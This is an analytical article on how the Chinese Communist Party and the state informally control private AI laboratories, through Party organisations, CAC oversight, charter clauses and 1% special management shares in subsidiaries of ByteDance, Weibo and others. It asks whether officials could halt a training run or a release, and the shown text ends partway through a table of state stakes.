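# Party committees, special management shares and informal state control over Chinese AI firms

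## How the Party and the state reach private companies in China

Private companies in China answer to both the state and the Chinese Communist Party, which sets policy for the state and chooses its senior officials. The state can give a company legal orders. Party and state can also make a company comply without a legal order, through a Party organisation (a unit of the Party inside the company), a special management share (a state holding of about 1% with more rights than its size would normally give), window guidance (an instruction from a regulator, often oral and unpublished), or pressure on founders and staff. These informal means have drawn new attention since 2025, when private Chinese laboratories began to release artificial intelligence (AI) models close to the best in the world. It is unclear whether Beijing could use these means to stop such a laboratory.

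### Party bodies and state bodies

The State Council, China's cabinet, oversees the ministries and commissions, including the Ministry of Science and Technology and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency. These are legally administrative agencies, so when they refuse a licence or impose a fine, they have to follow statutes on licensing and penalties, publish certain information, and face appeals and lawsuits.

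Those rules mostly do not apply to Party bodies, which include the Central Committee, its propaganda and personnel departments, and the commissions through which the top leaders coordinate policy. China's Supreme People's Court held in 2018 that the rules on open government do not generally require Party organisations to disclose what they produce, according to *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), an analysis by DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy.

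The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and most public AI services, belongs to both the Party and the state. It began in 2011 as a small office under the State Council to clean up online content. In 2014 it merged with the office of a Party group on cybersecurity that Xi Jinping chaired. In 2018 the Party raised that group to a commission, and the State Council described the CAC as "a single institution with two nameplates" and placed it among the bodies directly under the Central Committee. The US-China Business Council's *Cyberspace Administration of China/ Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission* (2021) gives the same address and telephone number for both names. The agency's head, Zhuang Rongwen, was also a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department, and in 2022 the CAC's website listed his propaganda post first and his state post last.

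The CAC's double status as a Party and state body affects how it operates and how companies can challenge it. It uses its state name when it writes rules and issues fines, and DigiChina found that it generally follows the procedures for administrative agencies. But it publishes no organisation chart, budget or annual report on openness. In 2022 its website offered aggrieved companies two remedies, reporting breaches of Party discipline or writing to the director's mailbox. It is unclear whether anyone can sue the CAC. A court ruled in 2019 that its counterpart in Harbin could not be sued because it was not an administrative organ, but the Shanghai counterpart was a defendant in 2020 and seems not to have disputed that it could be sued. DigiChina found no cases against the central body.

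The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) shares control of AI policy with other agencies. According to a 2025 analysis by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, the science ministry took the lead when it ran the investment drive after 2017, and the CAC replaced it during the crackdown on technology firms from 2020. The National Development and Reform Commission then gained influence, and it is listed second, after the CAC, on the generative AI rules of July 2023. The order of signatures matters because budgets and careers in the Chinese government depend on it.

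### How a technology group is built

Chinese law restricts foreign ownership in several sectors, including much of the internet, so a group that wants foreign capital splits into separate companies. The listed parent, a holding company usually based in the Cayman Islands, sells shares in New York or Hong Kong. The operating subsidiary, based on the mainland, holds the licences and runs the service. Where the ownership limits apply, the parent holds no shares in the subsidiary. Chinese citizens, often the founders, nominally own the subsidiary, and a set of contracts transfers its profits and voting rights to the parent. Lawyers call this arrangement a variable interest entity.

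In *The CCP Absorbs China's Private Sector*, an essay for the Hoover Institution, Johnson (2023) calls these structures legal fictions that the Party tolerates as long as they bring in technology and capital. He argues that investors who worry about whether the contracts are legal are treating an extralegal problem as a legal one, and that Beijing will leave the structure alone for companies it wants listed abroad and find fault with it for others.

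The operating subsidiary is the natural place to start for anyone who wants to influence the group, because it holds the licences and employs most of the staff. A state body that buys 1% of the subsidiary need not appear among the listed parent's shareholders. Before a company offers a generative AI service to the public in China, it must also register the service with the CAC, a step known as a model filing. *Move fast, but obey the rules* (The Star, 2026, reprinted from The New York Times) reported that when the AI developer Zhipu went public, it warned investors that regulators might not always find it in compliance with the country's AI rules, which "may expose us to significant legal, financial and operational consequences".

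By May 2026, China's race to build large models had narrowed to five start-ups, according to Caixin's *China’s Tech Sector Catches AI Funding Fever* (2026): Zhipu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and StepFun. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and StepFun has restructured to follow them. Moonshot was raising private money at a valuation of up to $18 billion. DeepSeek had long avoided outside investors but was seeking them at a valuation of about $44 billion, with foreigners excluded. A central state fund now holds a voting stake in it. Three much larger groups also build models: ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which is still private and worth around $600 billion, and the listed companies Alibaba and Tencent.

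### What ownership does and does not explain

*Beyond Ownership* (Milhaupt and Zheng, 2015) argues that the Chinese state has less control over its own firms, and more control over private ones, than its shareholdings suggest. If so, the usual way to judge state control of a company, by who owns it, is misleading in China.

Their evidence on state firms includes a March 2010 order from the agency that supervises the central state-owned enterprises. The agency told 78 enterprises whose main business was not real estate to leave the industry. By December 2012 fewer than a quarter had done so, and many had expanded their property business.

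In the private sector, the NDRC summoned the main cooking oil producers to three regulatory talks (*yuetan*) in 2010 because it was worried about food prices. At such talks, an agency criticises managers and demands changes. The NDRC had legal power to set prices for only a short list of goods and services, and it routinely used these talks with firms outside the list. At one of the meetings it told the producers to freeze their prices for four months, and they complied. In Shandong, the owner of a private steelmaker fought a provincial plan to merge the company into a state-owned group, even moving 30% of its assets into a Hong Kong-listed company, but the state group took 67% of the firm in 2009.

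Milhaupt and Zheng attribute the pattern to what they call capture. Large firms of every kind prosper by staying close to officials and serving official goals, because officials hand out credit, subsidies and market access. Ninety-five of the hundred largest private firms, and eight of the ten largest internet firms, had a founder or controller who was or had been a member of a party-state body such as a people's congress. These seats carry little power, so they are better evidence that a firm is close to officials than that it obeys them.

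The two professors do not claim that ownership is irrelevant or that the government has unlimited control over private firms, and their own evidence shows limits to that control. Dozens of state-owned companies failed to carry out a direct order from their supervisor for almost three years, so a private company might be able to do the same. The private cases also concern prices and mergers in old industries, where officials could easily see whether a firm had complied. Work inside a research laboratory is harder to observe than a shelf price.

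An objection to the thesis comes from later work by one of its own authors. *Party Building or Noisy Signaling* (Lin and Milhaupt, 2021) studied a 2015 policy that required state-owned enterprises to write a role for the Party into their corporate charters. Between 2015 and 2018, about 90% of listed state firms did so, compared with nearly 6% of listed private firms. Formal ownership was thus a strong predictor of adoption, though the gap exaggerates its importance because the policy bound state firms and was not aimed at private ones. The variation among state firms is better evidence, since they were all under the same instruction. According to SCCEI's summary of the study, *CCP Influence over China’s Corporate Governance*, the state firms that complied tended to have more direct state shareholding and fewer steps between themselves and the government in the chain of ownership. Among private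 firms, adoption was most common where directors or chief executives had political connections, as one would expect from *Beyond Ownership*. Ownership and connections therefore both seem to matter for what firms put in their charters, but a charter clause is weak evidence of what a firm would do under pressure.

In *Party-state capitalism in China*, Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai give a broader account of the same shift. They argue that "party-state capitalism" now describes China better than the older label, "state capitalism". Under state capitalism, a government uses ownership and market intervention to develop the economy. In China, they argue, the Party's political survival now comes before development, and the party-state increasingly uses its power to discipline private capital and expects entrepreneurs to follow the Party line. Johnson goes further and writes that private firms are "fused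 with the party-state" and no longer private in any meaningful sense.

The view that political control simply comes first does not easily explain how the 2023 AI rules were made. In April of that year the CAC published a draft that would have required all training data and outputs to be true and accurate, which no developer could have achieved. Scholars published objections, and Baidu and other large companies lobbied quietly. The final version, released three months later, was much milder, and its information controls covered only services open to the general public. The CAC had given way on information, a matter close to the Party's concerns.

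Defenders of the thesis can answer that the Party needs growth to survive, so a retreat for the sake of growth is no exception. That may well be right, but the thesis then loses much of its predictive value, because a crackdown and a concession would confirm it equally. The Carnegie Endowment makes a more testable claim, that Chinese leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and loosen it when they feel behind or when the economy is weak. It adds that since DeepSeek's success in early 2025, confidence has been high, which favors tightening, while the economy has been poor, which favors loosening. The pattern therefore doesn't clearly predict whether leaders would now tighten or loosen control over an AI laboratory.

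### Four kinds of halt, and formal legal process

To "stop" an AI laboratory can mean any of four acts:

- Stopping a training run. Officials tell a laboratory to shut down the computation that is producing its next model (an invented example).
- Holding back a release. Regulators slowed approvals for new self-driving systems after three students died in a crash in March 2025 while using the carmaker Xiaomi's assisted-driving mode, as The Star reported.
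- Withdrawing a running service. In July 2021 the CAC ordered the apps of Didi, a ride-hailing company, out of Chinese app stores.
- Closing the lab. The nearest precedent comes from another industry, for-profit tutoring, which the government crushed in 2021 although it was worth tens of billions of dollars.

An official who can achieve one of these cannot necessarily achieve the others. Releases and running services face the public, so they depend on filings, licences and app stores that the state controls. A training run takes place inside a data centre, needs no model filing, and may be known only to the staff. A developer that has published open weights, which are model parameters anyone can download, can withdraw its own service but cannot recall the copies.

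Any of the four could happen with or without formal legal process, which here means a written decision by a competent body under a named law, with reasons and a way to challenge it. China's Administrative Punishment Law sets out such a process for fines, revoked licences and business closures, and a 2021 overhaul strengthened the rights of the accused. Several other statutes allow an agency to suspend a service. A case can meet the definition only in part. When the CAC fined Didi $1.2 billion in 2022, it named the laws the company had broken but withheld the full decision on national security grounds.

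Officials have several reasons to give orders informally. An informal order can take effect the same day, since nobody has to draft a decision or hold a hearing. If the order proves unpopular or mistaken, the official can deny having given it, because the company appears to have changed its mind. The company also has no document to appeal against.

Outsiders have trouble establishing whether state pressure has changed anything at a company. Shortly after opening its security review of Didi, the Cyberspace Administration of China opened reviews of two more companies. According to DigiChina, it announced no result for either. The public learned that the reviews were over from short statements in which the companies said they had corrected unspecified problems.

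Proving a state order to a foreign government or court is harder still, as a dispute over vitamin C showed. In the early 2000s a Chinese trade chamber, staffed by former officials, reviewed and approved the export prices of all the country's vitamin C producers. American buyers sued the producers for price-fixing. The producers replied that their government had compelled them, and China's Ministry of Commerce took the unusual step of telling the court the same. In 2011 a federal court in New York rejected the defence because none of the laws and regulations put before it required the firms to fix prices. Milhaupt and Zheng fault the judge for looking only at the formal texts and ignoring Beijing's habit of imposing policy outside them. An appeals court accepted the Chinese position in 2021, ending the case after some sixteen years. The ministry had published rules to support its claim that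 it had given an order. Beijing would have less evidence to offer if it halted an AI training run by telephone and then wanted to assure another government that the run had stopped.

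## Party organisations inside technology companies

A Party organisation is the informal channel closest to a laboratory's work because its members are company staff. A Party member on the engineering team may know when a training run began, while outside officials rely on what managers choose to tell them. In the early 2000s the Party invited private entrepreneurs to join. Since Xi Jinping took power in 2012, it has asked companies for firmer political allegiance, and Party organisations have multiplied in firms of every ownership type.

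### How a unit forms and whom it answers to

Article 30 of the Party's constitution, which is separate from the state's, requires any enterprise with three or more full Party members to form a Party organisation (English text in China Daily, 2023). New members spend a year on probation and do not count towards the three. The rule applies to both state and private firms.

The smallest unit is a branch. The Party's trial regulations on branch work, *中国共产党支部工作条例（试行）*, repeat the threshold of three and normally limit a branch to 50 members. A company with more members may have a general branch or a committee. The Party Constitution sets no membership numbers for these larger units. Forming one depends on the size of the membership, the needs of the work and approval from a higher Party organisation.

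Managers have little say in whether their company has a Party unit, since only a higher Party organisation can decide to form or dissolve one. The older version of the Company Law, in China Daily's *Companies Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), obliges companies to "provide the necessary conditions" for Party organisations to carry out their activities, and the 2023 revision kept this duty. The phrase most naturally covers a room, time for meetings and perhaps some money. It does not oblige anyone in the company to take the unit's advice.

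Members elect the unit's leaders for terms of three to five years, but the Party organisation one level up must approve the choice of secretary. That organisation can also transfer or appoint leaders between the unit's congresses when it thinks this necessary. A secretary who displeased the local Party leadership could therefore lose the post without an election.

The Party organisation directly above a private company's own is usually local. Article 33 gives the Party committees of subdistricts and townships, the lowest tier of local administration, overall leadership of the basic units in their area. Above them are the committees of the district, the city and, in most of the country, the province, and then the Central Committee. An order passed down through these levels from Beijing to a laboratory's Party branch might go through three or four local committees, each of which would have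 to carry it out. A lower body may ask a higher one to revise a decision it considers unsuitable, but if the higher body insists, the lower one must comply and not disagree publicly.

### What a unit may do, and why it cannot order a halt

Article 33 treats state-owned and private firms very differently. In a state-owned enterprise, the Party committee plays "a leadership role" and is to "discuss and decide on major issues". The Party's regulations for these enterprises, translated in CSIS's *中共中央印发了《中国共产党国有企业基层组织工作条例(试行)》*, likewise aim to strengthen its "overall leadership" of them. (CSIS is an American think tank.)

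In private firms, Party units implement the Party's principles and policies and are to "guide and oversee their enterprises' observance of state laws and regulations". They lead the trade unions, the Communist Youth League and similar groups. They also promote unity among staff, protect the legitimate interests of all parties and encourage the healthy development of the business.

None of these tasks lets the unit order management to stop work. The unit leads the union and the youth league, but Article 33 does not put it in charge of the company. Its oversight concerns whether the company obeys state law, which would give a secretary no basis for stopping a lawful training run. The drafters could have granted the unit a power of decision, as they did for Party committees in state firms one paragraph earlier.

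Under the *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), a company bears the consequences of what its legal representative, a director or manager, does in its name. A Party secretary who holds no such post cannot cancel a computing contract or withdraw a product on the company's behalf. The Party sends standing teams of discipline inspectors into state-owned enterprises, but the article that provides for these teams does not mention private ones.

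A serious objection to this reading is that a private firm's unit must still implement the Party's policies, which can cover almost anything. If the Central Committee decided that no Chinese laboratory should train models above a certain size, every unit would have to help carry that out, even without a state law to the same effect. Every member, however senior, is also personally bound by the oath taken on joining to carry out the Party's decisions, observe its discipline and protect its secrets.

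Suppose a district Party committee tells the secretary of a laboratory's Party branch to have a training run stopped. The secretary can ask the committee to revise the order but, if it refuses, must try to carry the order out. The branch can hold a meeting, and the secretary can press any managers who are Party members to end the run. Members who refuse risk one of five Party penalties: a warning, a severe warning, removal from Party posts, probation, or expulsion. None of these removes anyone from a job at the company, and managers outside the Party don't face them at all. The branch could also ask members with access to the computers to shut down the run themselves, but they would be defying their employer without a legal order to protect them.

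A party secretary's influence depends on who belongs to the branch. A branch of junior staff could only discuss stopping a training run, while one that includes the chief executive and the head of engineering could stop it in an afternoon, because those two already have that power through their jobs.

Party members may also fear an investigation more than the expulsion that can follow it. Johnson regards the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, the Party body that investigates corruption and disloyalty among members, as the main instrument of Party control over private business. An investigation can frighten an executive in a way that a branch meeting cannot. But the commission and its local counterparts have their own powers and could investigate a member even if the company's branch was inactive.

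### Counts of Party units and what company charters contain

Official figures show how widespread Party units are but give little information about those in private technology firms. EHangzhou's *CPC membership reaches over 101 million* (2026) lists 5.43 million basic-level organisations at the end of 2025, up 181,000 from a year earlier. The total includes units in villages, schools and government offices as well as in companies. The report states that Party organisations exist in nearly all subdistricts, townships, communities and villages, but it contains no similar statement about businesses.

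Most units are small. China Daily's *每日一词* (2025) breaks down the total for the end of 2024 into 4.61 million branches, 330,000 general branches and 306,000 committees. The Party had just over 100 million members at the time, or about 22 per branch. These figures count units that exist on paper, so a branch that meets monthly to read speeches counts the same as one whose secretary attends every board meeting.

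Corporate charters are better evidence, because they record the role a company has formally accepted for the Party. Lin and Milhaupt used them to study the 2015 policy on Party clauses in state-owned firms. They searched the filings of all 3,446 non-financial companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen for amendments made from 2015 to 2018, and checked the results by hand against articles of association and meeting minutes. They found that 1,046 companies had added Party clauses, about 145 of them private.

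The researchers identified ten provisions in a template the government published in 2017. Some are symbolic, such as a promise to follow the Party Constitution. Others give the Party a role in decisions or appointments. The table covers seven of the ten and shows how often firms that amended their charters adopted each one.

| Provision | State-owned adopters | Private adopters |
|---|---|---|
| The company has an internal Party committee | 99.7% | 98.6% |
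| The company pays for Party activities | 90.3% | 80.0% |
| The board consults the committee before major decisions | 74.4% | 36.6% |
| Management consults the committee before major decisions | 41.4% | 13.8% |
| The Party can nominate directors and managers | 65.9% | 22.8% |
| Top executives also sit on the Party committee | 58.3% | 25.5% |
| The chairman is also Party secretary | 34.3% | 4.8% |

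Nearly all the private firms that amended their charters accepted a Party committee, and most agreed to pay for it, but few gave it a part in running the business. Lin and Milhaupt conclude that these firms were mainly signalling loyalty without letting the Party into their corporate governance. The firms that amended their charters made up under 6% of listed private companies. About 2% of all listed private companies required their boards to consult a Party committee, and under 1% required their managers to.

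Even where such a clause exists, it requires consultation and does not mention a veto, though that distinction may matter less than it seems. Lin and Milhaupt judge that the strongest clauses in effect rank the Party's decision rights above the board's, since few directors would want to overrule a committee that had just objected. If a laboratory had to consult its committee before a major release, the committee would at least have notice and a chance to delay it.

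Outside shareholders can resist Party clauses because amending a charter takes a two-thirds vote. In January 2017 Tianjin Real Estate Development, a state-controlled company, failed to win enough shareholder votes for its clauses. The agency that supervises state enterprises then suspended such amendments at companies where the state held less than two-thirds of the shares. Tianjin Real Estate Development tried again in May and won almost unanimously. In *Foreign Political Interference in the Governance of Listed Companies*, Chen and Lin (2021) study Hong Kong-listed Chinese businesses during the same campaign and argue that interactions among a company's stakeholders shape the market's response to political interference.

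Charters may also understate the Party's influence. State-owned groups had internal Party committees that handled management appointments and discipline long before the 2015 policy, and the new clauses put this practice into writing. A private company could likewise consult its Party secretary on every large decision without mentioning it in its charter, and a company with foreign investors might have good reason not to disclose it. The low adoption rates are therefore strong evidence that private firms avoided formal commitments, but much weaker evidence that they kept the Party out of their decisions.

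The study's sample, drawn from Shanghai and Shenzhen, also leaves out the largest internet groups, whose parents list elsewhere, and start-ups that have not listed. Its data end in 2018, just as official expectations of private firms were rising. In September of that year the securities regulator revised its governance code for listed companies. According to Glass Lewis, a shareholder advisory firm, the revised code required companies to establish Party organisations but confined the charter clauses to state-controlled firms. In December 2019 the Central Committee and the State Council called for the first time on private enterprises to set up internal Party committees. Adoption among private firms may well have risen since then.

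To find out whether a Party unit changes a company's decisions, researchers would need to compare similar firms with and without units, or the same firms before and after a unit formed. They could use the three-member threshold for forming a unit, because firms with two Party members and firms with three may otherwise be similar. Even then, most decisions of interest to the Party leave no public trace, and a manager who expects an objection may drop a plan before anyone objects.

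### Alibaba, Ant and ByteDance

The large technology groups have Party organisations. In his case studies, Johnson describes complex internal ones at Alibaba and its financial partner, Ant, and concludes that companies rarely mention such bodies in the materials they give to investors. He found ByteDance's internal organisation harder to determine, and critical press coverage of the company's ties to the party-state had done little to clarify it.

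Johnson argues that having Party organisations at these companies corresponds with behaviour that serves the party-state. He takes this as a sign that the Party uses private companies for its own purposes, such as propaganda, surveillance and emergency mobilisation. The correspondence is plausible, but it is weak evidence that the organisations caused the behaviour. The companies also depend on regulators for licences and on officials for goodwill, and some have directors whom the state appointed through special management shares, any of which could produce the same conduct. Without a large Chinese technology group that lacks a Party organisation to compare them with, nobody can tell from such cases how much difference the organisation makes. Johnson relied on public material, much of it online, and acknowledges that he could not otherwise verify its accuracy.

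Alibaba's experience in 2020 suggests that an elaborate Party organisation may do little to restrain a founder. Jack Ma publicly criticised China's financial regulators in October, and state agencies outside the company halted Ant's share offering in early November. If the Party organisations at Alibaba and Ant were meant to keep their leaders in line, they failed in this case. Party secretaries may have warned Ma in private and been ignored, which would show that they could deliver a message but not enforce it.

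People who hold both a corporate and a Party post deserve more attention than the Party units. A vice-president who is also Party secretary hears from the local Party committee as secretary and can instruct staff as vice-president, so the unit's lack of formal power hardly matters. In a comment letter to the US securities regulator, Lin and Milhaupt argued that companies should disclose such dual appointments because knowing about them helps investors judge how much influence the party-state has over a company.

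Having an employee as party secretary can also benefit the company. A secretary whose salary and shares depend on the firm has reasons to soften an awkward instruction, or to persuade local officials that compliance would be costly. To judge whether the secretary gives the party influence over the company or the company influence over officials, an outsider would need to know who chose the secretary and whether that person's next job was likely to be in the company or in government.

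### DeepSeek and High-Flyer

Searches in Chinese and English found no evidence of a Party organisation at DeepSeek or at High-Flyer, the hedge fund group that created and financed it. A small branch could exist without leaving any public trace, but any claim about what such a branch would do at DeepSeek is speculation.

*China's DeepSeek has close ties to Beijing* (2025), from the American-funded broadcaster Radio Free Asia, describes strong connections between DeepSeek and the Communist Party under the heading "Party links". Its evidence is that authorities in Zhejiang province listed a High-Flyer entity as a national high-tech enterprise in December 2023, and that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting in January 2025 at which Premier Li Qiang sought opinions on a government report.

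Neither the high-tech label nor the meeting with the premier shows whether the company has a Party unit. The label brings tax breaks and other support, and it is common. Jamestown Foundation's *Predicting the Next 'DeepSeek Event'* reports that 13,191 companies in Zhejiang received it in 2023. The meeting shows that senior officials had noticed Liang, but it is not evidence of Party control inside the firm.

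The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, did find other dealings between DeepSeek and the state. In 2023, DeepSeek's Beijing company was one of thirty main drafters of a planned national standard on the security of automated decision-making. The foundation found nothing to confirm internet users' speculation that the Chinese Academy of Sciences backed DeepSeek, which was based partly on the company's Beijing office being on the same street as one of the academy's institutes.

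The duty to form a Party unit probably applies to DeepSeek. Its Beijing company had between 100 and 499 employees in early 2025, according to recruitment sites that the foundation consulted. About one person in fourteen in China is a Party member, so a workforce of that size very likely includes at least three. But the duty is weak evidence that DeepSeek has formed a unit. Even some listed state-owned firms, which are far easier to supervise than a young private laboratory, had not adopted the required Party clauses by the end of 2018.

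If DeepSeek has a Party unit, its location would matter. DeepSeek's Hangzhou company wholly owns its Beijing company, and the two share a legal representative. A branch in Hangzhou would normally answer to a Party committee there, and a branch in Beijing to one in Haidian, the district where the Beijing company has its office. The Jamestown Foundation thinks DeepSeek's most important operations are probably in Beijing, so a Hangzhou branch might know little about a training run that engineers in Beijing were managing.

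### A chain of command or a source of information

Party organisations in private firms could be a chain of command that Beijing has not yet needed to use, or they could serve mainly to gather information, recruit members and let companies display loyalty. The Party's rules support the first reading. Lower units must obey higher ones, secretaries need approval from above, and members swear to carry out decisions and keep secrets. A network built on those rules could pass an instruction from Beijing to a laboratory without anything a court would recognise as an order. Johnson's account fits this reading because he describes the Party's means of securing compliance from private firms as extralegal and largely invisible to foreign investors.

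The case for the second reading rests more on the purpose of Party units and on what companies have agreed to. The Party Constitution gives basic units eight main tasks, which include organising study, training applicants for membership, finding talented people and learning what the public thinks of the Party's work. A Central Committee opinion on united front work in private business, reproduced in CSIS's *中共中央办公厅印发《关于加强新时代民营经济统战工作的意见》*, has a similar tone. It calls private entrepreneurs "our own people" and seeks to unite them more closely around the Party. United front work is the Party's effort to cultivate people outside its ranks. The charter data also support this reading, because private firms accepted symbolic provisions far more readily than provisions that gave the Party powers.

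A defender of the first reading could fairly reply that a branch's routine activities reveal little about what it would do in an emergency. A branch that spends ten years on study sessions still has a list of members, a line of contact with the district committee and a secretary whom that committee approved. Charter data cannot rule this out. But the network would also have to work against the interests of the people who run it. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek, Unitree, and the Six Dragons* (2025) describes a February 2025 conference in Hangzhou at which the Party secretaries of all 13 districts announced their goals for the year. Many of the goals concerned the city's six celebrated technology start-ups, including DeepSeek.

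The province also pairs leading companies with senior officials who act as their advocates. A district secretary who has promised growth from such a firm has reason to question an instruction to halt its work, and the rules allow a request for revision before compliance. Such a request would delay the halt and spread knowledge of an order that Beijing might prefer to keep quiet. An instruction with the Central Committee's full authority would probably still be carried out, but one from a single ministry or a mid-ranking official might not be, since a ministry is outside the chain of command that gives a company's branch its orders.

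On present evidence the second reading describes ordinary practice better, but the units could still matter in a halt. Beijing can instruct a laboratory's management without them, for example by having a regulator call or by summoning the founder, but it has fewer ways to find out whether engineers have really stopped a training run. Party members on the staff could tell it. Units must report on their work to the organisation above, and a member who kept quiet about a secret run would risk discipline if it came to light.

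A Party unit may therefore be more useful for checking that a company has halted training than for ordering it to stop. Its usefulness as a check would depend largely on whether members understood the work well enough to notice a training run continuing under another name, and whether they would report colleagues whose bonuses, like their own, depended on the next model.

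## Special management shares in platform subsidiaries

A special management share, or golden share, usually gives its holder a seat on a private company's board, whereas a Party secretary has no vote there unless the company gives the secretary a seat. State bodies hold such shares in subsidiaries of Weibo and Kuaishou, and of ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, the three large groups that build AI models. Officials acquired these shares to police news and video, but the shares might also give them a say over AI.

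Caixin's *With Golden Shares, Governments Rewrite the M&A Rulebook* (2026) reports that other governments increasingly take golden shares in cross-border mergers, to the discomfort of Chinese companies expanding abroad. According to Global Voices' *China Mandates State-Private Management Model to Censor the Internet* (2016), the holder of a golden share usually stays out of daily business, but the Chinese version puts the holder inside management.

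### From selling down to buying in

The Party's leaders proposed special management shares in a November 2013 decision on economic reform. Item 39, in the translation hosted by the USC US-China Institute, provides for a trial of the shares in important state-owned media organisations that had become companies. It also invites private capital into online publishing and allows it to take controlling stakes in state-owned film and television producers. Wei (2023), citing people involved in the policy discussions, reports in *China's New Way to Control Its Biggest Companies* that the shares were meant to let the state give private investors majority ownership of media firms without fully losing control.

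Regulators soon applied the idea to private companies that the state had never owned. In the spring of 2016 they were discussing at least two plans, one of which concerned online news. According to a Bloomberg report in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, people familiar with that plan said the government would grant news licences in exchange for a board seat and a stake of at least 1%. The government's representatives could block content but would stay out of other business decisions, and the shares would earn no dividends.

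The other plan, from the media regulator, concerned video sites and went further. State companies could buy up to 10% of a site, the South China Morning Post reported, citing Caixin. The proposed rights included screening programmes in advance and taking part in decisions on investment, partnerships and senior appointments, according to Global Voices. The regulator met the video companies on 18 May and suggested that they sign non-binding agreements with state companies by 10 June, according to Global Times' *Govt mulls new ways to oversee video websites*. Caixin's report was no longer online by the time that article appeared.

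The media regulator also advised state groups to ask for a stake of at least 1%, a board seat and the right to review content, according to a Financial Times investigation that The Irish Times carried in January 2023. Most later deals with known terms resemble this advice.

The CAC wrote the shares into its rules on online news in May 2017. Article 6, in DigiChina's *Internet News Information Service Management Regulations* (2017), places news providers "meeting conditions" under a special management share system and leaves the details to later CAC rules. It does not specify the conditions, the size of the stake, the price or the rights attached to the shares. The media regulator's 2016 rules on online publishing have a similar clause that also leaves the details for later. Article 6 applies only to providers that meet the conditions, although Sayari's *China's Use of Golden Shares* (2024),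 a brief from a company that sells corporate data, describes the 2017 rules as an order to all online news providers.

The rules define news as reporting and comment on public affairs, such as politics, the economy, military matters and foreign relations, and on sudden incidents. They cover websites, apps, forums, microblogs and live streams that carry news. They do not address software development, so officials could not rely on them to obtain a special management share in an AI laboratory unless the laboratory also ran a news service. The rules also require every provider to have an editor-in-chief with overall responsibility for content, a post that became important in ByteDance's deal.

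The first special management shares were in two start-ups, Beijing Tiexue, which ran a nationalist military forum, and Yidian Zixun, a news app. In 2017 the website of the People's Daily, the Party newspaper, agreed to pay 7.2 million yuan for 1.5% of Tiexue. According to regulatory filings described in Fox Business' *Beijing Pushes for a Direct Hand in China's Big Tech Firms*, the deal gave the buyer a board seat and the job of reviewing everything on the site at Tiexue's expense. A person familiar with the Yidian Zixun deal said that Beijing's internet regulator and a fund backed by the CAC and the finance ministry had paid 70 million yuan for 1%. An official from the regulator then worked in the company's office as a special board member, with a veto over editorial decisions.

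Price was an obstacle at the largest groups. In 2017, 1% of Tencent's listed parent would have cost over $4 billion, and some companies expected the plan to fail because of the cost and the risk of shareholder lawsuits. Buying into a mainland subsidiary largely avoided both problems. In April 2021, three state groups paid 2 million yuan for 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese unit, about a thirty-fifth of the reported price for 1% of Yidian Zixun. At that price, the whole unit would have been worth 200 million yuan, or roughly $30 million. The price may have been low partly because contracts can pass a subsidiary's profits to its offshore parent. Even so, an ordinary investor could hardly have bought a seat on the unit's board for 2 million yuan.

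### How a 1% holder gains a veto

Under China's Company Law, shareholders in a limited company vote in proportion to their capital unless the company's articles of association set a different rule. Under the default rule, a 1% shareholder cannot elect a director against the wishes of the others. It also cannot, on its own, block decisions that need two-thirds of the votes, such as a merger or a change to the articles, because blocking them takes more than a third.

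Any further power has to come from the company's articles or from a shareholder agreement, which is a contract among the owners. Either can let a named shareholder nominate a director and can list decisions that need that director's consent, known as reserved matters. Rights in the articles are generally safer for the holder, because a shareholder can ask a court to cancel a board resolution that breaches them, while breaching a shareholder agreement usually leads only to a contract claim. A company files its articles with the registry but can keep a shareholder agreement private. An outsider who looks up a company's owners will see the 1% stake but not the rights attached to it.

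A hypothetical subsidiary has three directors, two chosen by the company and one by a state fund that owns 1% of the subsidiary. Each director has one vote, and a resolution needs two votes, a majority of the whole board. The middle column of the table shows the case where the articles of association reserve no decisions for special approval, and the right-hand column shows the case where the decision needs the state director's consent.

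| Situation | No reserved veto | Reserved veto |
|---|---|---|
| The company's directors back next year's computing budget and the state director objects | The budget passes, 2–1 | The budget fails |
| The company's two directors disagree about the budget | The state director decides | The state director decides |
| The state director stays away and the other two approve the budget | The budget passes, 2–0 | The budget fails for lack of consent |
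| The state director proposes closing a service and the other two refuse | The proposal fails, 1–2 | The proposal fails, 1–2 |
| Managers start a training run within a budget that the board has already approved | The board does not vote | The board does not vote |

A veto can block a new decision but cannot force the company to end an activity already under way. The state director could block next year's computing budget but could not use the veto to stop a training run covered by this year's. The director could veto such a run before it began only if the articles made every large training run a reserved matter. The director could also bargain, for example by withholding consent to something the company badly needed until managers agreed to stop the run. That might work well, but the agency behind the director could apply the same pressure without owning a share.

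Even a director who loses every vote reads the board papers and can question managers. This access may be more useful than the vote to an agency that wants to know how much a company is spending on computing, and on what.

ByteDance's charter has both kinds of provision. The Financial Times saw documents showing that the state shareholder could nominate one of the unit's three directors. The shareholder chose Wu Shugang, a Party official who had run the CAC division that supervises online commentary. Wu had a say over business strategy, investment plans, mergers and profit distribution, and a vote on the top three executives and their pay. The other two directors could outvote Wu on some of these matters. The article does not specify which, so others may have required Wu's consent.

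Wu's position was much stronger on content. The unit could not appoint or dismiss its editor-in-chief, who acts as the group's chief censor, without approval from the state shareholder's director. Wu could also chair a content safety committee or choose its chair, and could call a board meeting at any time. The Financial Times describes the first power as a right to appoint the editor, but the clause it quotes gives only a right of approval. In a dispute, Wu could keep rejecting candidates but could not install one whom the company refused to propose.

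### Five stakes

Sayari traced the stakes in the five groups through Chinese corporate records, and The Irish Times adds detail on three of them. Four of the buyers are companies connected to the CAC and its investment fund, and their names all begin with Wangtou, Chinese for "internet investment". Sayari gives no figure for Tencent's stake, but the others are all 1%.

| Group | Subsidiary | State buyer | Date | New director |
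|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo | Beijing Weimeng Chuangke | Wangtou Tongda | By January 2023 | — |
| ByteDance | Beijing ByteDance Technology, now Beijing Douyin Information Service | Wangtou Zhongwen | April 2021 | Wu Shugang |
| Kuaishou | Beijing Kuaishou Technology | Beijing Radio and Television Station | Late 2022 | Shi Yesen |
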